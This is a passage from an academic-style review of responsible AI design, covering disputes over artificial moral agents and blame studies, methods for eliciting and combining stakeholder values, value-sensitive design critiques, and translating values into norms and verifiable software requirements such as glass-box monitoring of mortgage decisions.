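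Other researchers have mostly adopted the version that centres on people. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019), which sets out a framework for research on companies, ties accountability to the system's stakeholders but looks for responsibility in what developers think and do. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise interprets Dignum's principle as requiring developers and organisations to take responsibility for their systems.

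### The dispute over artificial moral agents

If people are always responsible, it is less clear why anyone should build an artificial moral agent. In a 2011 IJCAI paper, Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime had objected to treating machines as moral agents, calling a machine "just an artifact" in the title. Dignum cites them as researchers who place the whole responsibility with the developer. The argument for doing so is that a machine's makers choose its goals and how it pursues them. If a dispenser is "responsible by deliberation", the company that sold it and the hospital that bought it can both blame the machine.

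Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raised another objection in 2019. They examined the reasons researchers give for building artificial moral agents, such as preventing harm and earning public trust, and found them inadequate. They argued that commercial development should stop until someone provided better reasons. A machine can work in a morally sensitive setting without making moral judgements. For example, a drug dispenser that blocks lethal doses does not need a theory of ethics to be safe.

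The argument from public trust looks especially weak. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people did not want machines to make morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. A company that advertised its dispenser as a moral agent might well lose customers, whether or not this aversion is justified.

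Dignum could reply, though she would have to give up part of her 2017 table. She could use "artificial moral agent" to describe how a machine decides, without implying that the machine is to blame for the result. Autonomous systems will make choices that affect people in any case. A dispenser that serves whoever asks first follows a moral rule, even if nobody thought of it as one, and an explicit ranking of values is easier to examine and dispute than an unstated rule. The book is consistent with this position, since it denies that AI systems can be responsible but still has a section on designing artificial moral agents.

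This answers Bryson and Kime better than it answers van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who could agree that values should be explicit and still say that the hospital should write the rule itself or leave the decision to a nurse. The case for an artificial moral agent depends on how often conflicts arise that are too fast for a person and too varied for a fixed rule. Dignum does not estimate this frequency, which probably differs a great deal between a hospital ward and a motorway.

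Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents and starts from two conditions that go back to Aristotle: a responsible person must control an action and know what they are doing. A nurse who cannot tell why the dispenser recommends one patient does not meet the second condition. On this view, the machine's explanation still matters because it lets the nurse answer for the decision, even though it doesn't make the machine accountable.

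### Whom people blame

People may blame machines whatever philosophers conclude about them. Dignum cites an experiment that Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues published in 2015. They asked participants to imagine a runaway train carrying four miners through a coal mine. If nobody acts, the train will hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it to a side rail will save them but kill a miner who is working there. Some participants read that a repairman faced this choice, and others that an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" did.

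The researchers ran two online experiments with 316 people in total and asked what was permissible, what was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the man, to sacrifice one miner to save four. They also blamed the robot more than the man for failing to do so. Dignum concluded that people apply different norms to robots, and that researchers need to find out how far society will accept each way of making moral decisions.

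The difference depends heavily on how researchers present the robot. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 follow-up by Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues, added pictures to the story. In the first experiment, 633 people rated blame on a sliding scale. They gave the human an average of 47.9 points for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. They blamed a mechanical-looking robot less for switching (24.0) than for doing nothing (31.4). But they judged a humanoid robot much as they judged the human, although the text described both robots in the same words. The difference between the mechanical robot and the human also disappeared when the text drew attention to the single miner.

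A second experiment, with 941 people, failed to reproduce the result. A third, with 423, reproduced it when participants read only text, but the evidence was weaker when they also saw a picture of the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz noted that the effect is fairly small, so some replications are likely to miss it.

Across the three experiments, between 23% and 35.5% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame when they explained their answers. People who do this in such studies typically say that a robot has no moral capacities or that its programmers are responsible, which is much the same view as Bryson and Kime's. Most participants were willing to blame the machine, which is what critics of artificial moral agents fear.

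Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the work in Japan, where an earlier study by Komatsu had not found the same pattern of blame. In their first experiment, they followed the original design closely and analysed answers from 503 people. Of those who read about the robot, 16.3% rejected it as a target of moral judgement, compared with an average of 32% in the American studies. They ran a second experiment in Japan and the United States at the same time. Some of the norms that people applied differed between the two countries, but participants in both blamed robots relatively more than humans for failing to intervene.

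There is less support for the related idea that people want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 people, used a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

Chen and Xie (2026) reused the mine train scenario with 1,002 American adults in *The Alignment Target Problem*. They asked whether switching the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it, but did not ask about blame. The same share, 71.1%, found the switch permissible for the repairman and for the robot. More people said that the robot should act (78.7%) than said that the repairman should (73.1%), but a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

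Chen and Xie also told some participants that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The share who found the switch permissible fell by about nine percentage points, to 61.8%. When asked about the engineers' decision to program the robot this way, 62.9% found it permissible. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules once they can see the human decisions behind a machine. If so, making Dignum's chain of responsibility visible could change what people will accept from the machine as well as whom people blame. However, the drop only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and results with this mine train scenario have failed to replicate before.

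## Whose values, and how they are found out

An agent cannot act in line with people's values until somebody finds out what those values are. Dignum notes that people often leave their values implicit when they deliberate, so developers need methods for drawing them out.

To find out what people value, agent researchers identify the values that matter in a context, estimate how each person ranks them, and combine the rankings. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person's ranking depends on culture and on the decision at hand, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

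### Finding the values that matter in a context

Schwartz's ten values apply to all of life, so they are too general to help much with any particular decision. A town planning its energy supply learns little from knowing that its residents rank security above self-direction. It would learn more by asking whether they care more about preserving the landscape or about energy independence. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), whose name is Greek for "values", presents a method for producing lists of such context-specific values. The method divides the work between people and software.

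The method starts with a large collection of written opinions. In spring 2020, for example, an online consultation asked Dutch citizens which Covid-19 restrictions the government should lift first. Participants chose among policy options and could explain their choices. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." The researchers had 59,461 comments like this, too many for anyone to read.

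Each annotator first works alone. The software turns every comment into a list of 768 numbers to measure how close two comments are in meaning. It then shows the annotator the comment farthest from everything the group has seen and from the values this annotator has already recorded, so annotators see a wide range of opinions and few near-duplicates. After each comment, the annotator can add a value with a name and some keywords, or revise an earlier one. The comment about nursing homes might suggest "mental health", with "loneliness" and "stress" as keywords. Annotators stop once several new comments in a row have led to no changes, and they can then look up similar comments to clarify a vague value.

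The annotators next meet to merge their lists. The software presents pairs of values, starting with the two most similar, and the group decides whether to merge, reword or keep them. At the end, the annotators check the list against Schwartz's definition of a value, leaving out his condition that values hold across contexts. They also write a goal for each value. The goal for mental health, for example, is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

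Liscio and colleagues tested the method with six annotators in two groups of three. Both groups worked on the Covid comments and on 3,221 comments about energy policy from residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. For each topic, annotators worked alone for a little over an hour on average, and merging their lists took up to two more hours. The groups arrived at 11 and 9 values for Covid, and 14 and 13 for energy.

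Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated how much each value would help a policymaker, without knowing which list it came from. They rated the Covid values much more useful for decisions about Covid than about energy, and the reverse for the energy values. Another 52 people, recruited online, rated how clear the values were, and 81% of the values averaged at least 4 out of 5. The least clear was "distrust", which stood for the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf.

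The researchers also checked whether the two groups had found the same values. They asked the online participants to label 100 comments on each topic, then measured how often labels from the two groups' lists fell on the same comments. Every value overlapped with at least one value in the other list, but the test was lenient because a single shared comment counted as an overlap. The annotators were all researchers who worked on values, and nobody did the task without the software, so the study cannot show how much the software helped.

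In 2022 the team added Schwartz's ten values to the comparison and increased the number of online participants to 72. The same two graduate students rated the context-specific values as more useful than Schwartz's for the topic those values came from. The online participants found Schwartz's values about as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy values, perhaps because psychologists have spent years refining Schwartz's list. But when the participants labelled comments, they used the context-specific values more often and agreed with one another more. Agreement was low with every list, so people can interpret even context-specific values quite differently.

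Whoever chooses the comments decides whose values can appear on the list. The Covid comments came from residents who took part in an online consultation. Nurses might have produced a different list, and people who do not use the internet could not contribute. Axies starts with opinions that have already been collected, so developers still need a stakeholder analysis to decide whom to ask.

### Estimating how a person ranks them

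How people say they rank their values can be a poor guide to what they do. Liscio and colleagues cite work by Ryan Boyd and others, who found that values inferred from people's writing, such as Facebook posts, predicted behaviour better than questionnaires like Schwartz's. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues found a similar gap for moral dilemmas. They told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock unless the participant chose to shock a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know this. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, and people were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse when the choice was only imaginary. The runaway mine train experiments therefore show how people judge a story, which may differ from how they would act.

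Another method is to infer people's values from their choices. Suppose a driver cares only about safety and speed, and gives safety a weight of w and speed a weight of 1 − w. A back road scores 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for speed, while the motorway scores 0.4 and 0.7. If the driver takes the back road, then 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) must be larger than 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w), so w is above one third. On another day, the driver chooses a road that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for speed over one that scores 0.6 and 0.3, so w must be below five sixths. Further choices can narrow this range.

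Most behaviour consists of many steps, and researchers have no ready-made table of scores for it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both the scores and the weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns points to what it does, and learns to collect as many points as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from the behaviour, assume that it is the best possible, and look for a reward function that would make it so. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead, such as a person's statement that one whole journey was better than another.

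In their model, each value has its own reward function, which measures how well an action accords with that value. A person's value system is a set of weights on these rewards. Keeping the values separate lets an agent explain its behaviour in terms of values, which an agent that has only learned to imitate people cannot do. The method needs the names of the relevant values at the start, so something like Axies has to identify them first.

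The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero points for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Researchers therefore need further criteria to choose among the functions that fit. Correlated values make this harder, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note of their simulation of route choice, which is inspired by Shanghai's road network. If the safest road is nearly always the quickest too, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether the driver cares about safety or speed.

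The model also assumes that values are the main guide to behaviour. This is reasonable for simulated agents, but less so for people, who often act from habit or necessity. For example, someone may take a slow road to avoid a toll without preferring slow roads. Inferring values from choices avoids some of the errors in surveys but introduces others, so it would be sensible to show people the inferred ranking and ask whether they recognise it.

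### Combining different people's rankings

Stakeholders can understand the same value differently, as with privacy in the health app. Pigmans, Aldewereld and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Values*, give the example of water safety in the Netherlands. Nobody in a planning dispute opposes it, but one party may take it to mean preventing floods and another recovering from them quickly. They will then disagree about rules such as a ban on building on riverbanks. Any method for combining value systems therefore has to account for how people interpret values as well as how they rank them.

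In earlier work, Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues look for a single compromise for everyone and let the decision-maker choose the kind of compromise. The options range from minimising the total distance between the compromise and people's own positions to minimising the distance for the person furthest from it. Suppose three people give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Minimising the total distance puts the compromise at 0.2, while protecting the person furthest away puts it at 0.5. Choosing between these is itself a moral decision that no data about the three people can settle.

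*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement of a single compromise. It describes each person by a set of weights on the values, a table that rates every option under every value, and a tolerance that limits how far an agreement may depart from their own position. Each person's agent links to agents whose positions lie within both parties' tolerance. In every round, it moves a little towards the agents it is linked to, while its own preferences pull it back. Links break when positions drift too far apart, and new ones can form. Agents that remain connected converge on a shared position, so each separate cluster reaches its own agreement.

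If a person rates an option r under a value with weight w, and the group settles on a rating of x, the person's utility from that rating is −((x − r)/(1 − w))². The utility is zero when x equals r. It falls as x moves away from r, and it falls faster when the person cares more about the value, which means a higher w.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with four friends, here called Ana, Ben, Carla and David, who must choose between a private car and car sharing. The friends rate both options from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. If each tolerates a distance of 5 between rating tables and 0.3 between sets of weights, only Carla and David are close enough to link up, at about 4.7 and 0.24. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.) Carla rates the private car 3 for safety and gives safety a weight of 0.3, while David's rating is 1 and his weight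 0.4. The rating that maximises their combined utility is 1.85, slightly nearer to David's than the plain average of 2 because he cares more about safety. Ana and Ben keep their own ratings of 7 and 3. A single agreement among all four would have set the rating at about 3.1, far from Ana's 7.

The researchers applied the method to value systems that an earlier study had estimated for 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. The widest tolerance put everyone in one group, and the narrowest produced 45 groups, many with only one person. The researchers preferred an intermediate setting with eight groups. One group's top choice was to make the municipality the sustainable energy provider for the whole country, an option another group ranked last. A single average would have hidden this disagreement. The same method divided 36 European countries into two groups, one leaning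 towards religiosity and the other towards permissiveness.

Participants' utilities were higher on the whole under separate group agreements than under a single compromise, but partly just because smaller groups tend to fit their members better, and a group of one would fit perfectly. The researchers set the tolerances from the distances in the data, without asking participants how much they would compromise. A municipality with eight agreements may also still have only one energy budget. The researchers suggest different policies for different districts, which would work if like-minded people lived near each other. Otherwise the groups would have to negotiate.

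### Values people hold and values that deserve weight

All of these methods describe what people value, and in 2010 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value-sensitive design could do no more than this. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote her complaint that the approach has no method for telling "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Designers who take moral direction from what stakeholders say commit the naturalistic fallacy, because they infer what ought to be from what is. Manders-Huits and Sollie conclude that designers can use value-sensitive design to recognise and describe values but not to criticise them. Manders-Huits also objected that it has no clear procedure for identifying stakeholders.

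In the Axies study, one group's list of Covid values included "acceptance of misbehavior" and "conformity" alongside "equality". A policymaker may well want to know that citizens care about all three, but an agent that promoted everything on the list would treat them as the same kind of thing.

Friedman and her colleagues claim that some values are universal, and they support this with evidence from psychology and anthropology. Jacobs and Huldtgren reply that even if everyone holds a value, that is only a fact about what people believe. Agreement across cultures may be some evidence that a value is worth having, but many cultures have also agreed that women should obey men. *About VSD*, on the method's website, distinguishes the values of stakeholders from those of designers and those that the technology explicitly supports. Designers therefore need not build in every value that stakeholders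 express, but they need grounds for leaving one out.

Jacobs and Huldtgren accept the criticism and want to repair the method by adding an ethical theory. They reject grand principles such as "maximise utility" as too abstract to settle particular cases. They also fault reasoning purely from case to case, because it hides the principle that makes two cases alike. They favour theories in between, such as the principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine, which include respect for autonomy. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on such principles, and a design team can spell out what each one requires in its own field. But Jacobs and Huldtgren admit that two teams may still balance the same principles differently, and they leave the choice of theory to the designers.

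Another reply leaves the decision with the people affected but requires them to do more than state a preference. Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, draws on a tradition in which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. Van de Poel similarly proposes collective moral deliberation, and Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* requires designers to examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable. These replies answer the charge that value-sensitive design must accept whatever values people already hold, but they do not supply a test that a program could run. In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* repeated the criticism that the method struggles to separate defensible values from users' preferences.

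### Social acceptance and moral acceptability

Verdiesen, Dignum and van den Hoven (2018) make a similar point about public decisions in *Measuring Moral Acceptability in E-deliberation*. They argue that participation leads to results that people accept, but that these may not be morally acceptable, since people sometimes accept bad proposals and reject good ones. Their example is Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement. Rural voters, who had suffered most from the guerrilla war, supported the agreement, but urban voters, who had suffered much less, defeated it.

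*MOOD*, by Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues, including Dignum and van den Hoven, proposes an online platform of the same name, short for Massive Open Online Deliberation, that would help people reason about moral questions together. Students at Delft built a prototype in a ten-week course. A user proposes a question, such as how to improve the air in a city centre, and has four weeks to gather ten votes of support. Participants then suggest alternatives and argue for and against them, giving a source for every factual claim. If enough users report a claim as false, a randomly selected panel checks it and can pass it on to experts.

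The platform then measures acceptance and acceptability separately. For acceptance, participants rank the alternatives, and a voting rule called the Schulze method compares them in pairs to find a winner. For acceptability, participants answer questions about each alternative. These questions are adapted from a psychological questionnaire on moral concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. One asks whether the proposal would mean that someone is treated differently from others. The team had reworded the questions because test users found the originals hard to understand, but had not checked whether the new versions measured the same thing.

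Even a validated questionnaire records only what participants think about the morality of a proposal, so its result is another form of social acceptance. A ban on polluting vehicles treats their owners differently, but somebody still has to judge whether this is unfair. If most participants share a prejudice, it will affect their answers about fairness as well as their votes.

Verdiesen, Dignum and van den Hoven rely on deliberation to improve those answers. Participants should have accurate information, hear all the major positions, weigh the arguments sincerely and judge a view by its evidence, whoever holds it. They also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if each voter decides independently and is right more than half the time. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time.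 If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, so majority voting helps only when voters are right more often than not. Good deliberation may bring them closer to that, particularly when their mistakes come from missing facts or from never having heard the other side.

Separate results can still be useful to a policymaker. If the vehicle ban wins the vote but many participants say it would harm people who cannot afford a newer van, the city has reason to consider an exemption before acting on the vote.

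## From values to norms to software requirements

People can agree on a value, and on the reasons for holding it, without knowing how a programmer should implement it. A bank may want its mortgage software to be fair, but that goal does not specify which applications the software should refuse. Somebody has to turn the value into norms and the norms into requirements. Agent researchers were well placed to help because they already wrote norms for software.

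### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel's values hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which he applied the hierarchy to housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and two norms that serve it are that hens should have enough living space and nests to lay in. The requirements for living space include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

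Designers can build the hierarchy from the top down or from the bottom up. Working down, they ask what welfare means for a hen, and then how much space is enough. Working up, they take a requirement and ask what it is for. The height of 40 cm is required for the sake of living space, which in turn serves welfare. Working up is useful for existing products, whose makers may never have written their values down.

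These steps cannot be made by logic alone. The norm of enough living space does not imply a figure of 450 cm², and a designer who chose 600 cm² would not contradict it. Choosing a figure takes knowledge of hens and a judgement about what is enough. In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), van de Poel therefore asks whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether it is a sufficient one. Living space is an appropriate response to animal welfare but not a sufficient one, because a hen with plenty of room and nowhere to lay eggs would still fare badly. A requirement has to be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and what designers must do.

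An area of 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. At the lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. A team can therefore fill in every level of the hierarchy correctly for a product it should not be making.

The institute's report also criticized the diagram for going straight from values to norms, although van de Poel had spent much of the lecture on choosing a conception of the value. The report proposed a fourth level for that choice. The choice can change the requirements, as it did with privacy in the health app. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, say that people often overlook this.

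Stakeholders can also draw up their own hierarchies and compare them to see where they disagree. Two groups may share a conception of privacy and differ only over a requirement. They may also accept the same requirements for different reasons, which van de Poel compares to John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. If two values conflict, a designer can try to specify one of them differently. For example, a lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety equipment, so a team that had specified sustainability as low weight might look at recyclable materials instead.

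### What counts as what

Agent researchers also linked abstract and concrete terms using an idea from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed piece of paper counts as money in one country but not in another. Such rules are useful for software institutions because they connect the abstract terms that keep norms stable over time to the concrete facts that agents deal with.

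In *Ontological aspects of the implementation of norms in agent-based electronic institutions*, Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues (2006) apply this to European data protection. They use "operable data" to mean the data that an institution may store and process. For the Dutch police, a suspect's race and blood type can both count as operable. In a hospital, blood type usually counts, but race counts only for illnesses closely related to it. The Spanish organisation that allocates organs for transplant may use blood type, but the law explicitly forbids it to use race.

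All three institutions follow the same norm of processing only operable data, but they define "operable" differently. A personal agent that checked what organisations knew about its principal could therefore keep one norm and change the definition as it moved from the hospital to the police, without needing a complete model of each institution's regulations.

"For the sake of" and "counts as" both connect something concrete to something more abstract. "For the sake of" gives a reason, as when a website asks for permission for the sake of consent, even if most visitors may click without reading. Saying that the click "counts as" consent is a stronger claim, because it means that clicking is enough for consent in this context. A program can use this claim to infer consent from a click, but it cannot check whether the claim is true.

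### The course website

Huib Aldewereld, who co-wrote the paper on operable data, later worked on software design at Delft with Virginia Dignum and Yao-Hua Tan. In their 2015 handbook chapter, they propose a framework called Value Sensitive Software Development (VSSD). Aldewereld and Dignum summarise it in *Social Responsibility in System Design* and explain the problem it addresses. Developers usually translate values into requirements at the start and then work only from the requirements. Once they lose sight of the values, they cannot consider other ways to translate them.

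VSSD treats software as an organisation of services, which are separate components (such as a payment service) that work together. It describes the software through three views. The value view contains the organisation's values, norms, rules and procedures, and largely overlaps with van de Poel's hierarchy. The domain view describes the setting, including any existing systems. The modelling view sets out the architecture, which has to fit the other two views.

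The framework also has three levels of abstraction. At the abstract level, developers define basic concepts with little context. At the concrete level, they add the context and the norms that apply in it. At the implementation level, they build the details.

The example is a website where Delft University of Technology offers open online courses. The value of privacy leads to the norm of data consent, and then to the requirement that the site ask users for permission to store a cookie, which lets it remember, for example, which courses they have taken. The value of equality leads to the norm of easy access for all, and then to a service that reads the pages aloud. The domain view adds the rule that users must register before they can take a course, and the modelling view puts the steps in order: registration, course selection, payment, and access.

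Suppose the university now wants a tablet app, which does not use cookies. Developers who had only the old list of requirements might drop the prompt as obsolete. If they also had the links, they could trace the prompt to data consent and privacy, and then look for another way to support them. Aldewereld and Dignum suggest a secure connection for registration, after which the app and the server exchange only anonymised data. The personal data stays on the tablet, and the designers assume that the user owns the tablet and is responsible for its security.

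This solution protects privacy through a different norm. The cookie prompt gave users a choice, whereas the app sends less personal data and does not ask them anything. That suits people who understand privacy as secrecy, but those who understand it as control have lost that choice. The assumption about ownership also fails if a family shares the tablet or a school lends it out. Developers can use the links to see which value to protect when they replace a component, but people still have to judge whether the replacement protects it.

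Aldewereld and Dignum left three tasks for later: formalising the links, verifying systems built with the framework, and modelling more cases. Even in their diagram of the course website, they drew explicit links only within the value view. Developers still had to work out how to get from that view to the architecture.

### A glass box around a black box

At Umeå, Dignum worked on systems that nobody can inspect, for example because they are too complex or contain trade secrets. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking such a system from the outside, against explicit norms about what may go in and what may come out. The same check therefore works for a neural network and for a list of rules.

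In the interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders use "counts as" statements to translate values into norms, and then translate the norms into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. Each requirement exists to serve a norm. The observation stage consists of monitoring, simulating or formally verifying the system to check whether it meets the requirements.

Their example is software that decides on mortgages. Fairness between the bank and the customer might mean that the bank should not risk losing its money and that customers should get a loan they can afford. Let L be the loan, V the price the house would fetch if the bank had to sell it, m the monthly payment and y the customer's expected monthly income. Two possible norms are:

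N1: if L < 0.7V, grant the loan.

N2: if m < 0.3y, grant the loan.

Under this interpretation, complying with N1 and N2 counts as fairness between bank and customer in the context of this bank's mortgages. Suppose a customer earns $4,000 a month and wants to borrow $200,000 for a house worth $300,000 in a forced sale, with payments of $1,000 a month. The loan is 67% of the value and the payments are 25% of income, so both norms require the bank to lend. The monitor needs only these four numbers and the software's decision to check compliance. If the software refuses the loan, the monitor records two violations and can no longer infer that the software is fair.

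If the same customer earned $2,500, the payments would take 40% of income and N2 would no longer apply. N1 would still require the bank to lend, even if the customer had no income. The bank could adopt a single norm that required it to lend only if both conditions held, which would protect it better but guarantee loans to fewer customers. Whether the bank must lend when either condition holds or only when both do is thus part of what it means by fairness. Aler Tubella and colleagues want any norm the bank chooses to be explicitly connected to a view of fairness, but they do not defend their particular figures.

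Fairness between customers is harder to check. One possible norm is that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Checking this requires comparing pairs of applications, and 10,000 applications make almost 50 million pairs. The norm can also force the same decision on customers whose incomes are more than $100 apart. If three customers earn $3,000, $3,090 and $3,180, the first must get the same decision as the second, and the second the same as the third, so all three must get the same decision. With enough customers in between, the bank would have to give the same decision to customers with very different incomes.

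A machine must therefore be able to verify a norm with a reasonable amount of resources. Aler Tubella and colleagues note that a norm can be easy to build in but hard to monitor. A bank could train a neural network on its past decisions so that it treats similar cases alike, but the bank could not easily show that the network never strays too far from those decisions.

A rule can also be too strict or too loose. Capping mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but when that rate falls to zero, the lender cannot charge any interest. Capping it at two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem but may do little to guarantee fairness.

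Privacy limits the information the bank can use. A couple who expect a baby and plan to work part-time may soon have only 75% of their present income, and the bank would like to know this. The researchers suggest a compromise in which customers give the bank only the information they already give the tax agency. The bank then knows less about its risks, so it may lend more cautiously.

Aler Tubella and colleagues say that if the system stays inside the box, its owner can guarantee that it adheres to the value. That guarantee depends on how well the value was interpreted, because monitoring can establish that the software followed N1 but not that N1 is fair. Much of the work VSSD had left undone also remained, since the researchers still lacked a formal language for the requirements, a single formalism for the whole hierarchy and a working implementation.

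### Attempts to fill the gaps

Two of the same researchers soon made part of this more precise. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) have an "investigator" agent question a "suspect" agent about its inputs and outputs. In their example, the suspect recommends ten films to a user who names one. Independent action films by women are rare in its data, so its recommendations for people who like them may be poor. The norm is that when a user names such a film, the recommendations must span at least ten genres. It is written as a logical rule: if the named film's director is a woman, its production is independent and its genre is action, then the recommendations have high variety.

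A learning system may follow such a norm for one film and break it for a very similar one. Aler Tubella and colleagues treat the two results as arguments that attack each other, and ask whether similar inputs consistently lead to outputs with the same property, rather than requiring compliance in, say, 90% of cases. Someone must still decide which films are similar. The norm also uses variety as a measure of quality, so a system could pass by adding one film from each of several genres that the user dislikes.

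Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) automate the translation from norms to rules in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They work with a network of sensors that monitors a patient's health. For each normative goal, developers record the value, its source in law or ethics, and a definition in words and in logic. Software then translates the goals and tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and a checker looks for conflicts between the rules.

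In one test, the checker found a conflict that would block the system. A patient had switched from full to partial monitoring while the system was still tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent required the tracking to stop, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient. Because the researchers had kept the links between rules and goals, they could trace the two conflicting rules back to their goals. Stakeholders then have to decide which should take priority.

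The checker cannot verify that a formula captures its value. For example, the consent goal, as stated in words, restricts monitoring to vital signs that the patient has authorised, but its formula forbids the use of an unauthorised sensor if the patient has given full consent. By itself, the formula does not restrict monitoring of a patient who has given only partial consent, so another rule has to cover that case. A gap like this can exist without any conflict between rules.

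### Norms as limits, values as goals

In a hierarchy, norms replace the value once the designers have finished. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) proposes an architecture that keeps both. It treats norms as constraints that an action either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives that an action can promote to varying degrees. In a situation s, the norms determine a set of acceptable actions, and the agent chooses the action a from that set with the highest value v(s, a).

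Suppose the course website can store a student's history without asking, ask first, or store nothing, and these options score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for usefulness. Without norms, the site would store the history without asking. If a norm forbids this, the site asks first, provided that anything not forbidden is acceptable by default. Designers may not notice that they have chosen a default, but it can change the result. If only explicitly permitted actions are acceptable and nobody thought to permit asking, the site cannot use the best remaining option.

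The architecture also shows that translating a value into a norm can lose the ranking among permitted actions. One way to translate a value is to forbid every action that scores below a threshold, as the hen-house requirement does with floor space. Cages of 451 cm² and 2,000 cm² per hen then both comply, and the norm gives a farmer no reason to prefer the larger one. Sileno and Zurek call such a conversion lossy. An agent that still had the value could rank the two cages and revise its ranking after seeing how the hens fared.

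Norms can also exclude the best action. The hospital's agent would not help the ambulance crew even if it gave the patient's life a high value, because it searches only among acceptable actions. Sileno and Zurek therefore want people to keep assessing the norms against the values they are meant to promote. Their illustrative test sets a minimum for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets every minimum, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. The middle category is very wide, and would include an obligation to take an action that met the minimum for courtesy but not for safety or any other value.

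The proposal is conceptual and has not yet been built. It gives the links a clearer mathematical form than VSSD or the Glass-Box did, but designers still have to supply the norms, scores and thresholds. An agent's reasoning at run time determines how it can use them to set a norm aside.

### Where translation fails

One value can support norms that no system can satisfy together. In hiring, fairness may mean equal opportunity, which machine learning researchers have interpreted in several ways. Demographic parity requires the software to select the same share of each group. Equal odds requires it to be equally accurate for each group, both among qualified applicants and among unqualified ones. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified in the first and 20 in the second. Software that selects exactly the qualified people satisfies equal odds but violates demographic parity.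 Selecting 35 from each group satisfies parity but requires rejecting 15 qualified people from the first group and accepting 15 unqualified people from the second. Which norm is fairer may depend on why fewer people in the second group are qualified, and the applications do not contain that information.

A design can also meet its norm but fall short of its value. Engineers made light bulbs more efficient for the sake of sustainability, but people responded by using more lamps in more places, so the saving was smaller than expected. When a participant at his lecture raised this case, van de Poel acknowledged that designers often have to look beyond the product. The hierarchy breaks a value down into requirements for components, but designers can tell whether the value has been realised only from the behaviour of the whole system, including its users.

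The meaning of a value can change after a product is released. When Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, came into use, people nearby felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording. Limiting data collection could not have met their objection, which concerned the space around them. Van de Poel therefore wants designers to keep monitoring a product in use and to revise the hierarchy when a value, its importance or the best conception of it changes.

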